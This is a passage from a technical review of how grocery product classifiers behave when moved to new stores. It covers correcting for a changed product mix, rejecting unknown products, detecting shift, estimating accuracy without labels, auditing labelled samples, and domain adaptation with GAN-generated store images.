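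Correcting for a change that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy. On artificial data with equal shares in training and test, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9% with EM and to 86.8% with the confusion matrix. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a likelihood ratio test before correcting, to compare how well the old and new shares fit the new data. In ten runs at each setting, the test detected a change every time the shares had changed and never when they had not.

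### When packaging has changed too

Both methods attribute every change in the classifier's answers to the product mix. If store B's regular cola comes in a Christmas can, the classifier might recognise only 60% of those cans instead of 90%. With a true share of 40%, it would label 36% of crops regular (0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 20%). The equation then gives q = (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 23%.

Because of the Christmas can, the correction now also mislabels some ordinary regular cans. A crop that scored 0.90 for regular would fall to 0.60 with the true shares and keep its label, but with the estimated shares it falls to 0.40 and its label changes to sugar-free.

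A new camera could change how a product looks in images, just as a new can design could. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) says the assumption that appearance stays the same is often too strong, and gives the example of hospitals that use different equipment.

Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each source image by its product's weight and comparing the result with the target images. If only the product mix has changed, the two sets should be similar on average. A large remaining difference is a warning that appearance has changed too, because reweighting store A's crops cannot add images of a Christmas can.

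*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when appearance and class shares change together. It used 560 pairs of source and target data, made from 14 datasets, with natural differences in appearance and class shares changed by resampling. When the shares changed severely, most of the 13 popular methods tested for adapting a classifier with unlabelled target images did worse than a classifier with no adaptation.

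Two simple steps made the methods more reliable. The first is to train on roughly equal numbers of each class, using the classifier's own predictions as provisional labels for the target images. The second is to reweight the final scores using each class's estimated share of the target images. Together, the steps often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the shares changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. On images, reweighting alone slightly hurt three of the methods when the shares had barely changed.

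The results suggest that share correction is worth trying in a new store even if some packs look different. However, the data included everyday objects, satellite images and medical records but no shelf photographs, and most of the datasets have far fewer classes than a supermarket has products.

### When the equations have no reliable answer

The estimate also fails if the classifier can barely tell two products apart. Suppose it labels 82% of 500 ml bottles "500 ml", but also 78% of 1.5-litre bottles. The equation for the share of small bottles then divides by 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04, whereas the cola equation divided by 0.70. With 1,000 crops from store B, chance alone moves the share labelled "500 ml" by about 1.3 points, which moves the estimate by about 32 points. If the two rates were equal, any share of small bottles would fit the classifier's answers.

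A matrix in this condition is nearly singular. Lipton and colleagues show how it affects the error in the estimated weights ŵ, which with high probability satisfies

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

C is a constant, n is the number of labelled source images, m is the number of unlabelled target images and k is the number of products. σ is the smallest singular value of the table of joint shares, which gives the proportion of source images with each combination of product and answer. σ is zero when the equations have no unique solution. Halving σ makes the limit four times as large.

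Even a perfect classifier does not solve this problem in a supermarket, because σ cannot exceed the share of the rarest product. The RP2K dataset has 2,388 products, so σ would be at most about 0.0004 even if they were all equally common. The confusion matrix would have 5.7 million entries, many of which developers would have to estimate from a few crops. Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers of each class when nothing is known about the target.

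For a poor matrix, they also suggest using the average scores in place of the final answers, or merging the classes that the classifier confuses. If the two bottle sizes were merged, for example, developers could still estimate the cola's combined share. The 2018 algorithm makes no correction if σ is below a chosen limit, and it sets negative weights to zero. In the cola example, a negative weight would appear if the classifier labeled only 15% of crops as regular, which gives an impossible share of −7%.

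### Why a fixed classifier must misname an unknown product

If store B also sells a cherry cola that store A never had, a fixed classifier will give it another product's name. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, explain why the name often comes with high confidence. The network first computes a raw score for each product, and then a function called softmax turns the raw scores s into probabilities:

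P(i | x) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a clear crop of regular cola has raw scores of 11 for regular, 7 for sugar-free and 7 for lemonade. The cherry cola resembles all three much less and has raw scores of 1, −3 and −3. Both crops get a probability of 96% for regular. The percentage shows how much better regular fits than the other names on the list, even if none of them fits well.

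Unknown products also distort the estimated shares. Suppose cherry cola makes up 20% of the crops in store B, the classifier labels all of it regular, and 40% of the remaining cans are regular. The classifier then labels 58.4% of all crops regular, and the equation gives regular a share of 55%, well above the true 40% among the familiar cans.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* gives conditions under which the share of unknown products can be estimated. One is that each known product has some typical images that no other product could produce. In a shop, these might be crops with a legible "zero sugar". If the words are legible in 30% of store A's crops of sugar-free cans and in 12% of all crops from store B, the sugar-free share in store B is 0.12 / 0.30 = 40%. Doing this for every known product and subtracting the total from 100% gives the unknown share. But an unknown product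 with the same words on it would break the assumption.

The errors of many separate estimates add up, so the paper's own method, PULSE, uses those estimates only for the relative shares of the known classes. It resamples the source images to match those shares, then trains a second network to separate known images from new ones. The tests used seven datasets from vision, language, biology and medicine, with some classes removed from the source data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, PULSE raised accuracy from 67.1% to 86.1% and recognised 88.4% of the new images as new. On CIFAR-100, another such collection, it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 63.4% and recognised 63.5% of the new images.

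A shop would probably see smaller gains than these. The known classes looked the same in the source and target data by design, and the new classes in the photographs were different kinds of object, which are easier to separate from known classes than a new flavour in a familiar can.

### Rejecting crops that match nothing well

The usual remedy is a threshold. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes a rule that finds the best-matching known class and accepts its name only if the match scores at least τ. The system can then make three kinds of error: accepting an unknown product under a false name, giving a known product the wrong name, or rejecting a known product. Raising τ reduces false names but rejects more known products, a trade-off that *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported for one of the first such methods for deep networks.

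*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) measured this trade-off on lookalike dwarf statues, using three general-purpose networks to match photographs to a reference collection. The test used 1,691 photographs of known statues and 1,691 of statues with no pictures in the collection. With thresholds that accepted 90% of the known statues, the three networks also accepted 21.6%, 38.3% and 67.4% of the unknown ones.

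Scoring each match by the margin between the best and second-best statues roughly halved these false names, because an unknown lookalike often resembles two known statues about equally. With the best network, the system then accepted about one in thirteen unknown statues. In a shop, this rule might also reject many correct matches, since a can of either regular or sugar-free cola would closely match both products.

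Whether a threshold is worthwhile depends on how many unknown products the store sells. Suppose the best network's rates also applied to groceries, so that it accepted 90% of known products and 21.6% of unknown ones. If 200 of 1,000 crops showed unknown products, the threshold would prevent 157 false names and reject 80 crops of known products. If only 20 did, it would prevent about 16 false names and reject 98 crops of known products, though the network would have misnamed some of these anyway. Even then, the threshold might be worthwhile for a shopper with a food allergy, but a shelf audit would lose many correct records.

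Chen and colleagues tried to improve on a single threshold by checking the proposed class itself. Their method, EGUR-A, measures four things:

- whether the image is close enough to that class's training images
- whether it is clearly closer to them than to another class's
- whether most of its nearest neighbours belong to the class
- whether it is nearer the class's centre than any other

The method takes the weakest result from its checks, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. It combines that result with a measure of how far the image lies from the known images in general.

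The table compares EGUR-A with an ordinary confidence threshold, with both set to reject the same share of known images. "Confident" unknowns are those on which the classifier was at least 90% confident.

| Images | Known rejected | Unknown accepted, threshold | Unknown accepted, EGUR-A | Confident unknowns accepted, threshold | Confident unknowns accepted, EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 9.7% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 19.8% |
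| Aircraft | 69.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 24.1% | 12.7% | 84.7% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted fewer confident unknowns in all three tests, but slightly more unknown birds overall. Both methods also rejected so many known images that few retailers could use them at these settings, because an audit that left out 70% of the familiar products would have little value.

A more capable network does not remove the problem. On aircraft, replacing an older network with a newer one raised the share of known images that the system accepted and named correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unknown aircraft that the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, the share the system accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The two networks had high confidence on different images, so these percentages don't show how much the total number of false names changed.

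Moving to another store also makes the threshold less reliable. The review *Open-world machine learning* (2024) notes that software can mistake a known item for an unknown one if the item comes from a different setting. A dim aisle or a redesigned pack could lower the scores of familiar products, so that a threshold set in store A rejects many more of them in store B. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* warns that one fixed threshold may not suit different datasets or different shares of new items.

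Several researchers therefore avoid a fixed product list. In *Fine-Grained Open-World Recognition*, a dissertation on supermarket products, Filax (2024) argues that developers often can't list every class in advance. *ShelfHelp* (2024), which describes a robotic cane for finding groceries, calls fixed classifiers impractical because there are so many products with slight variations. The cane's software matches images instead, as Zhang and colleagues at Walmart do, so developers can add a product without retraining.

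### When two catalogues label the same item differently

A classifier can also recognise a product correctly and still get the label wrong, because the target store's catalogue uses different entries. If store B has only renamed an item, a conversion table is enough. If store A lists cheddar and mature cheddar separately and store B lists only cheddar, developers can add the two scores together. The reverse is harder because a classifier that learned a single "cheddar" label has no separate score for mature cheddar, so developers need new labels.

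Adding scores can change the answer. Suppose a crop scores 0.35 for brie, 0.30 for cheddar, 0.25 for mature cheddar and 0.10 for gouda. Brie has the highest single score, but the two cheddars total 0.55. Software that picked brie first and then converted the name to store B's catalogue would miss the higher combined score for cheddar.

In November 2026, Leis and Ma measured how much accuracy such merging can add, and whether the classifier learns anything from it. Their collection has 165,769 web images of cheese in 1,824 folders, each named after the search that found its images. A filter trained on 208 hand-labelled images removed photographs of packaging, leaving 62,174 images. They then removed duplicates and used the 998 folders that still had at least 20 images.

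They then merged folders by name, so that "orkney extra mature cheddar" became "cheddar". This combined 191 folders into 37 groups and left 844 classes. A medium-sized network retrained on the merged classes averaged 30.4% accuracy over six runs, compared with 26.1% for the original classes.

Almost all of this gain came from scoring. When Leis and Ma kept the original network and only added up its scores within each group, accuracy rose by 4.25 points. Retraining added another 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.76. Smaller and larger networks gave nearly the same result. The conclusion depends on adding the scores. Converting only the top answer gives a gain about a point smaller, and the missing point would then seem to come from retraining.

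Most of the gain from merging came from grouping cheeses that the network confused. Having fewer classes explains little of it, since random groups of the same sizes added only 0.68 points. Leis and Ma also classified each merge by hand. Groups that combined different cheeses of one type supplied 94% of the gain, and groups that combined several names for one cheese supplied 7% (the figures overlap slightly). The "blue" group, with 43 folders, accounted for 1.8 points.

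Most of these extra correct answers would be too vague for a retailer. "Cheddar" is enough for counting types of cheese, but a checkout must identify the specific cheddar to charge the right price. Merging different names for one product avoids this problem, but it added only about 0.3 points in this collection.

Web images also limit what the study can show about stores. The photographs are not divided into a source store and a target store, so the experiment did not test a classifier trained in one store on another. The filter removed most of the packaging, which identifies a wrapped cheese on a shelf, and an accuracy of 30% is far too low for an audit. However, the comparison would work on shelf photographs. A chain that merges two stores' catalogues can rescore its old classifier with the merged labels before it credits any gain to retraining.

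## Detecting the shift in a new store, from 2018

When a chain opens a store, its cameras can produce thousands of shelf photographs on the first day, but nobody has labelled them. The classifier still gives every crop a name and a confidence, and the confidence can be high even when the name is wrong, as when it classified the unfamiliar cherry cola as regular with 96% confidence. Leave-one-store-out testing gives a range of accuracies to expect in new stores, but not where a particular store falls in that range. To find out, developers can compare the new photographs with the old ones, or have someone label a sample.

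### Comparing unlabelled crops from two stores

A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of data. Such tests work poorly on raw pixels, so developers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to do this. In a shop, the steps would be:

1. Take crops from the source store that were not in the training set, and crops from the new store.
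2. Run each crop through a network, and keep its product scores, its embedding or only the predicted label.
3. Compare the two sets of results, and raise an alarm if chance would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time.

For product scores, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one product at a time. If F_A(z) is the share of store A's crops that score at most z for that product, and F_B(z) is the same share in store B, the test uses the largest gap between them:

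Z = max |F_A(z) − F_B(z)| over all values of z

A common measure for embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar crops are within each store with how similar they are across the two stores. For predicted labels, a chi-squared test compares how often each product name occurs in the two stores.

A classifier with 2,000 products needs 2,000 Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, and some would raise an alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% limit by the number of tests, but it makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 crops from each store, it increases the gap needed to raise an alarm from about 6 points to about 11. If the only change is a redesigned pack that makes up 2% of the crops, the true gap cannot exceed 2 points. The tests would almost certainly miss it, even if the classifier misnamed every one of those packs.

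Developers can also train a second classifier to tell the two stores apart, using half of the crops from each store for training and the rest for testing. If the stores' crops are alike, it should be right about half the time. If it is right on 540 of 1,000 test crops, the stores probably differ, because guessing would get that many right less than 1% of the time. All crops from one photograph must stay in the same half, or the classifier can succeed by recognising the photograph.

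Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated shifts by rotating images, adding noise or removing part of one class, among other changes. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

| What the test uses | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Embeddings from an untrained network | 27% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
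| Predicted labels | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier that tells the two sets apart | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Class scores worked best for detecting shift, and every fixed classifier already computes them. With 1,000 images, they detected moderate rotations, shifts and zooms 90% of the time, but detected the removal of images from one class only 40% of the time. They could therefore miss the shift in a store that stocks much less of one product.

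Tests can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects on a turntable, with one half-turn as the source data and the other as the target. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of the digit collection, where the sixes slant slightly differently. Warmer lamps in a new store could likewise trigger an alarm without making the classifier less accurate. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a simulation where clothing images guided decisions about production capacity. Tests on the images raised more alarms as a harmless change in the images grew.

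Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the images that the second classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this worked with a small fraction of the labels needed for a full check. In a shop, however, the most distinctive crops might be those with the new chain's blue price tags, and accuracy on them could be much higher or lower than in the store as a whole.

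### Telling a change of stock from a change of appearance

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares tests on a classifier's scores with tests on embeddings, using X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Tests on scores were better at detecting a change in how common a disease was, while tests on embeddings were better at detecting a new scanner. With mammograms from 250 examinations, tests on scores detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on embeddings detected at least 80% for every trained network.

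The best embeddings for detecting shift came from networks trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs. A disease classifier learns to discard details that do not help with diagnosis, and those details may be what changed. A product classifier may likewise discard a camera's colour cast.

Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two tests to identify the type of shift. For a grocery classifier, the procedure would be:

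1. Test both the scores and the embeddings. If neither has changed, stop.
2. Estimate each product's share in the new store from the classifier's scores.
3. Resample the source crops to match those shares, and test the embeddings again. If the difference has disappeared, the product mix explains the shift.
4. If the embeddings still differ, appearance has changed. Test the scores again too. If they differed before resampling but no longer do, the product mix has changed as well.

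With 1,000 new images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of changes in disease frequency and 85% of mixed shifts. It would probably do worse in a supermarket, because these tasks had only two to four classes and step 2 is much harder with thousands of products. It also has no category for unknown products, and would probably classify them as a change in appearance.

Each examination in the mammogram experiments has four images. Roschewitz and colleagues always sampled and shuffled whole examinations, because treating related images as independent makes false alarms more common. For the same reason, a test on shelf crops should shuffle whole photographs.

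Some apparent shifts come from a technical fault. A smeared lens or a faulty software update can change every crop while the shelves stay the same, and the remedy is to repair the fault rather than retrain the classifier. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both technical faults and real changes on older labelled data to estimate current performance and how much a repair would help. Separating the two generally improved both estimates. The case study is about customers who cancel a service, but a developer could similarly blur labelled crops from store A to match a smeared lens in store B.

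### Looking for lower accuracy instead of any difference

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) proposed D3M, a method that should raise an alarm only when accuracy has fallen. It trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each image. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of images on which any one set disagrees with the network's main predictions. It repeats this on source images to find the normal level of disagreement, and raises an alarm if the disagreement on new images is higher than nearly all of those results.

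In one experiment, the new images were small photographs that researchers had collected to resemble an older dataset. Classifiers are less accurate on these photographs than on the older ones. With 50 images, D3M raised an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 12% for the test on class scores. Since the false alarm rate was set to 10%, the score test did hardly better than random alarms. The gap was smaller on tissue slides from other hospitals, where the score test detected 87% of the failures with 50 images and D3M detected 99%.

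D3M was much less consistent on heart disease records, where its detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69% but had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say that more samples may be needed. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that every set of predictions shares, such as calling the cherry cola "regular", because it stays low when the predictions match.

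### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, the mean of each crop's highest score. It is often too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A second method, difference of confidences, starts from the known accuracy in the source store and subtracts the fall in average confidence.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC). It chooses a threshold t on labelled source images so that

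share of source images with confidence below t = error rate on source images

The estimated accuracy on new images is then the share with confidence of at least t.

Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of 1,000 labelled crops from store A, where its average confidence is 95%. It makes 80 errors, and the 80 least confident crops score below 0.70, so ATC's threshold t is 0.70. In store B, the average confidence is 90%, and 190 of 1,000 crops score below 0.70. The estimated accuracy in store B is 90% using average confidence, 92 − 5 = 87% using difference of confidences, and 81% using ATC. Some crops above the threshold are misclassified and some below it are classified correctly, so ATC's estimate is accurate only if these two groups are the same size in store B, as they are in store A.

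The table shows the average error of each estimate, in percentage points. Garg and colleagues first adjusted the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on the source data. The version of ATC in the table measures confidence from all the scores, not just the highest.

| Change in the images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
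| CIFAR-10, added blur, noise and similar defects | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural changes | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 13 broad classes, new kinds of object in each | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| 26 classes of non-living things, new kinds in each | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC's estimates were the most accurate in every row, but its errors were much larger when familiar classes contained new kinds of object. The closest equivalent in a shop is a familiar product in a new design. An estimate wrong by 18 points would not help a retailer decide whether to use the classifier.

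A chain that has audited several stores could try to learn how a fall in confidence relates to a fall in accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested this on 17 classes of living things. They fitted a line to results for familiar kinds and used it on new ones. This reduced the error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any fitting. Earlier audits may therefore offer limited help with packs that none of those stores sold.

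Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every type of shift. In the earlier example of the two cola bottles, the crops look the same in both stores, so all the tests and estimates above would give the same results for both stores. ATC would estimate 80% accuracy in each, although the true accuracy in store B is 30%.

Lookalike packs can cause similar overestimates. If cherry cola makes up 20% of the crops in store B, and the classifier labels all of them as regular cola with 96% confidence, they all pass a threshold of 0.70 and count as correct, which alone makes the accuracy estimate 20 points too high.

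Newer methods improve some estimates but have the same limit. *ALSA* (2025) tested two versions of a method that uses the raw scores. On one set of newly collected photographs, one version was off by 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 for ATC. On images with added defects in 100 classes, ATC was off by 3.9 points and the two new versions by 6.6 and 7.3. A developer can't choose the best method for a new store without labels from that store.

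Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. One correction for all classes cannot fix both, so their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. They report that it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. To use it for groceries, a developer would need enough labelled source crops of each product, which are hard to collect for slow sellers.

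*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most estimates of a classifier's performance become unreliable because they rely only on evidence from that classifier, and adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. This could reveal errors that only the store's classifier makes, but a general model may also confuse two flavours when the print is illegible.

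Overestimating a classifier's accuracy is usually worse for a retailer than underestimating it, because an overestimate leads the retailer to rely on a bad classifier. *ODD* (2025) therefore reports how often each estimate is at or below the true accuracy, as well as its average error.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns the estimate into a yes-or-no test. The method combines 12 measures, most based on confidence, to predict whether each answer is right. It approves a classifier only if there is strong evidence that its accuracy has fallen by no more than a chosen margin. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, with the margin set to zero, it never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. This result may not hold for a store with a different product mix, because the method does not cover label shift.

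The method also has no guarantee unless its predictions are accurate in the new setting. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small sample there and correcting the margin:

corrected margin = margin + overestimate on source data − overestimate on new data

Suppose the chain accepts a 3-point fall in accuracy, and the method overestimates accuracy by 1 point in store A and 6 points in store B. The corrected margin is 3 + 1 − 6 = −2, so store B's estimated accuracy would have to be at least 2 points above store A's for the true fall to stay within 3 points.

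### Auditing a labelled sample

For a direct measurement, a person labels a random sample of crops from the new store. The person should not see the classifier's answer, because it could influence the label. If the photograph does not show the package size clearly, someone must check the pack on the shelf.

Suppose the classifier is right on 170 of 200 crops, or 85%. If the crops are independent, the 95% interval is

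85% ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 85% ± 5 points

But crops from one photograph share the same glare, blur and shelf, so the classifier often gets several of them wrong together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is zero if errors are unrelated within a photograph, and one if the classifier gets either all of its crops right or all of them wrong. With m crops per photograph, the effective sample size is

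effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If the 200 crops come from ten photographs, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 200 / 4.8, or about 42. The interval widens to about 11 points either way. Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because ten photographs give only a rough estimate of how much photographs differ.

| Crops labelled | Photographs | Crops per photograph | Effective sample | Interval |
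|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 42 | ± 10.8 points |
| 400 | 10 | 40 | 45 | ± 10.4 points |
| 200 | 40 | 5 | 111 | ± 6.6 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | ± 4.9 points |

Labelling twice as many crops from the same ten photographs barely narrows the interval, while spreading 200 crops over 200 photographs more than halves it. The photographs should cover different aisles and times of day, because photographs of one freezer can share the same glare.

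A random sample of 200 crops contains few examples of most products. The developer can label extra crops of rare products, but must then weight the results by each group's share of all crops. Suppose common products make up 90% of all crops, and the classifier is right on 90 of 100 crops of common products and 60 of 100 crops of rare ones. The store's estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%, not the 75% that pooling the 200 crops would give. Crops chosen because they looked unusual can reveal errors, but they do not belong in the accuracy figure.

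### Labels and contradictions from store records

A retailer's existing records can reveal errors. The store's product list is the easiest to use because it shows, before anyone takes a photograph, which products the classifier was not trained on. The list needs regular checking. *RPC* (2019), which presents a dataset for automatic checkout, notes that stock lists change continuously and that it is impractical to assume checkout images cover every product.

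Barcodes can supply labels. At a self-checkout with a camera, each scan can label a picture of the item with the exact product, including its size. For shelf photographs, an employee can scan a pack before photographing it. The scan would identify the cola bottle's size even when the crop does not show it. However, checkout images differ from shelf crops and contain more of the products that sell well, so they are better for measuring the classifier's performance at the checkout than on the shelves.

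For loose fruit, the label would come from the shopper's choice in the menu. Shoppers sometimes choose the wrong type of apple, and the classifier's suggestion may influence them. Counting every accepted suggestion as correct will therefore overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

Sales data rarely provide labels, but they can help reveal classifier errors. If the tills record 50 sales of soy drink in a week but the classifier never reports a soy carton on the shelf, someone should investigate. Detections without sales are weaker evidence of an error, because a product can stay on a shelf for weeks without selling.

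A planogram can reveal wrong and missing detections, as in the system of Tonioni and Di Stefano. But if a system uses the planogram to choose its answers, agreement with the planogram is no longer independent evidence that those answers are right. The same applies to barcode and sales data.

Staff corrections can also serve as labels, but staff correct only the errors they notice. A fall in corrections could mean that the classifier has improved or that staff have stopped checking. A random audit can distinguish between the two.

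Large retailers use people for such work. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) cites a report in The Information that about 1,000 workers in India manually reviewed roughly 70% of 2022 transactions in Just Walk Out, Amazon's checkout-free shopping system. Amazon denied this and said the workers did standard labelling and annotation.

### Checks for a store opening

A chain could combine these methods in the following order:

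1. Compare the store's product list with the classifier's labels. Record the unknown products and estimate their share of the shelves.
2. Take photographs with the store's own cameras, in every aisle and at different times of day. Look for blur, wrong colours and badly cut crops, and repair any faults.
3. Test scores and embeddings against those from source stores, keeping the crops from each photograph together. Look at the most unusual crops.
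4. Estimate accuracy from confidence. A low estimate is a reason to investigate, but a high one is not a reason to skip the audit.
5. Choose the lowest acceptable accuracy, then audit a random sample from many photographs. If the requirement is 80%, a result of 85% passes with an interval of 5 points but not with one of 11.
6. Compare the classifier's answers with barcode scans, sales and the planogram, and check any contradictions on the shelf.
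7. Review the errors for each product, starting with the most common confusions. Collect more crops of best sellers, new designs and lookalikes. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 leave room for an error rate of up to about 10%.

The last step matters even when the store passes the audit, because a classifier with 95% accuracy can still misclassify every pack of a product that makes up 1% of the crops.

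### Watching for later drift

The store will keep changing after it opens. *Map as a By-product* (2025) reports interviews with a store manager and two former part-time drugstore workers, who described major layout changes twice a year, seasonal changes every quarter and frequent smaller changes, such as new products. Three people are too few to represent all shops, but a chain could schedule an audit after each major or seasonal change in its own stores.

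A test repeated daily needs a stricter limit than a test run once. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors daily on 30 days of unchanged census data. With 100 records a day, the population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, raised false alarms on 29 of the 30 days. With 250 records a day, it averaged fewer than one day with a false alarm over the same period.

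The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are the same with and without it, so the study is weak evidence for the correction. Its sample sizes also don't transfer directly to photographs, which have many more features and come in related groups.

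A few new labels each month can make monitoring more reliable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small set of true labels with automatic labels for many more images. The same idea works for accuracy estimates. Suppose a confidence-based method estimates 88% accuracy on all of this month's crops. On a random sample of 200 labelled crops, it estimates 90%, but the true accuracy is 84%. Subtracting this 6-point overestimate from 88% gives 82% for the month. The paper's method also controls the overall chance of a false alarm when developers check repeatedly.

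Choosing which crops to label can save further work. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) follows gradual changes and uses the uncertainty of its accuracy estimate to guide the labelling. Its tests include yearbook portraits from several decades. Such a method could detect a change too late in a shop, where a new pack can replace the old one overnight, so a supplier's notice of a redesign should prompt new photographs at once.

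## Adapting the classifier to a new store, from 2019

When an audit shows that a classifier does badly in a new store, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on labelled photographs from that store, but this takes staff time in every store. From about 2019, researchers hoped to avoid this work by using unlabelled photographs from the new setting, or synthetic images that resembled them, while keeping the list of products fixed. This approach is called unsupervised domain adaptation, where a domain is a setting with its own distribution of images.

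Most of the retail experiments used studio or turntable photographs as the source domain and shelf or checkout photographs as the target. These experiments measure how well a method adapts to a new type of photograph, which is usually a bigger change than a move between two stores.

### Turning packshots into store photographs

Tonioni and Di Stefano (2019), in *Domain invariant hierarchical embedding for grocery products recognition*, trained three networks together. An encoder computes an image's embedding, a generator redraws a packshot to look like a photograph from a shop, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these generated pictures from real store crops. The generator and discriminator form a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which each network improves by competing with the other.

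Each training step uses a packshot p of one product, a packshot n of another product and an unlabelled store crop b:

1. The generator turns p into a store-like picture, a.
2. The discriminator learns to give b a high score, D(b), and a a low one.
3. The encoder learns to place a closer to p than to n.
4. The generator learns to make pictures that pass for real and are hard for the encoder, but still show the same pack.

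The encoder minimises a triplet loss:

L_encoder = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, one minus their cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the wrong product is further away than the right one by at least the margin m. Tonioni and Di Stefano made this margin depend on the product categories:

m = m_min + (1 − s) · (m_max − m_min)

where s is the share of the first product's categories that the second also belongs to. In the main experiment, m ran from 0.05 to 0.5. Suppose a generated picture of a cereal is 0.30 from its own packshot and 0.45 from another product's. If the other product is a cereal in all the same categories, the loss is zero. If it is a juice with no category in common, the loss is 0.30 − 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.35, and training pushes the two further apart.

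The generator minimises

L_generator = −log D(a) + λ₁ · L_change − λ₂ · d(a, p)

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the picture as a real store crop. L_change penalises changes to the overall look of the pack, because a generator that altered the artwork would train the encoder on the wrong product. The last term rewards pictures that the encoder places far from the packshot, which gives the encoder difficult examples to train on.

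After training, matching crops to packshots requires only the encoder. The training data were 3,288 food packshots, one per product, and 547 unlabelled shelf crops. The table shows how often the nearest packshot was the right one with VGG-16, an older network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | 938 crops, 3,288 packshots | Same crops, 8,403 packshots | 273 other crops, 8,597 new packshots |
|---|---|---|---|
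| None on groceries | 79.2% | 78.7% | 72.5% |
| Triplet loss with a fixed margin | 79.9% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| Category margins | 81.2% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Fixed margin and generated images | 82.9% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| Category margins and generated images | 83.2% | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| The same, with hard examples | 85.3% | 84.2% | 82.7% |

The last column is the most useful for a retailer. Tonioni and Di Stefano cut those 273 crops from their own videos of a grocery store and used none of the matching packshots in training. The 547 shelf crops came from a different dataset, so the generator had not adapted to this store. Accuracy still rose by 10 points over the network with no grocery training, and the right product was among the five nearest 95.9% of the time.

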